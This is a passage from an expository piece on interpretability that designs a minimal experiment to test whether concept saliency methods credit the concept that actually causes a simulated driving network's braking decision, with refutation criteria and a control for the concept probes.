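Kim and colleagues used random pictures to check that a concept means something. Randomising F checks that the saliency values depend on what the later layers learned. Passing this second check is a minimum requirement, since a method can respond to the weights and still credit the wrong concept.

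### A minimal test

A small experiment can combine the strengths of these designs. It needs a driving simulator that can show an obstacle and a pedestrian sign separately. Two networks train on the same frames, in which the sign accompanies 90% of the obstacles. One network learns to brake for obstacles and the other for signs.

A network may not follow the simulator's rule. A network that should brake for obstacles could rely partly on the sign, since that would usually work. The experimenter can prevent this with the training method from *InterpBench*, which assigns each object one direction in a hidden layer. During training, the inert object's activation, or anything else in the layer outside the direction that should control the action, is replaced with its value from another frame, and any resulting change in the output is penalised. Before computing saliency values, the experimenter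 uses the same kind of replacement to check that only the intended direction affects the action.

The test then computes saliency values for the braking logit minus the continuing logit on frames that show both objects, with an empty road as the baseline. If this difference is 2 on such a frame and −1 on the empty road, the saliency values divide 3 units among the concepts. In the network that brakes for obstacles, "obstacle ahead" should get about 3 and the sign about 0. In the other network, these values should be reversed.

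Several results would refute the saliency values. The clearest is the same ranking in both networks, because the frames are identical and only the cause differs. It would also count against the values if the inert sign's share exceeded a limit set in advance, such as 5% of the total, especially on frames where the sign appears without an obstacle. The same is true if the obstacle's value is near zero but replacing its activation stops the agent from braking. The plain gradient could give such a near-zero value if the output has levelled off.

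Wrong saliency values may come from the concepts rather than the calculation. A probe's direction for "sign" may be partly the direction for "obstacle", as with the earlier vector for "wet road", and the calculation would then be correct to give the "sign" direction credit. To check, the experimenter can repeat the calculation with the assigned directions. If the values are then right, the method for finding concepts needs fixing. If they are still wrong, the saliency method does.

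With only two concepts, a random guess ranks the right one first half the time. With ten separately trained networks, the probability of guessing right for all of them is about 0.1%. A method that passes can distinguish a concept that causes the action from one that has no effect, but it may still assign the wrong values when there are several causes. Experimenters can test this by training more networks that brake only when an obstacle and a wet road appear together, or that have a backup concept that triggers braking if the obstacle concept is removed. They must decide in advance whether the correct value for a concept is the effect of removing it or its share of the total effect.
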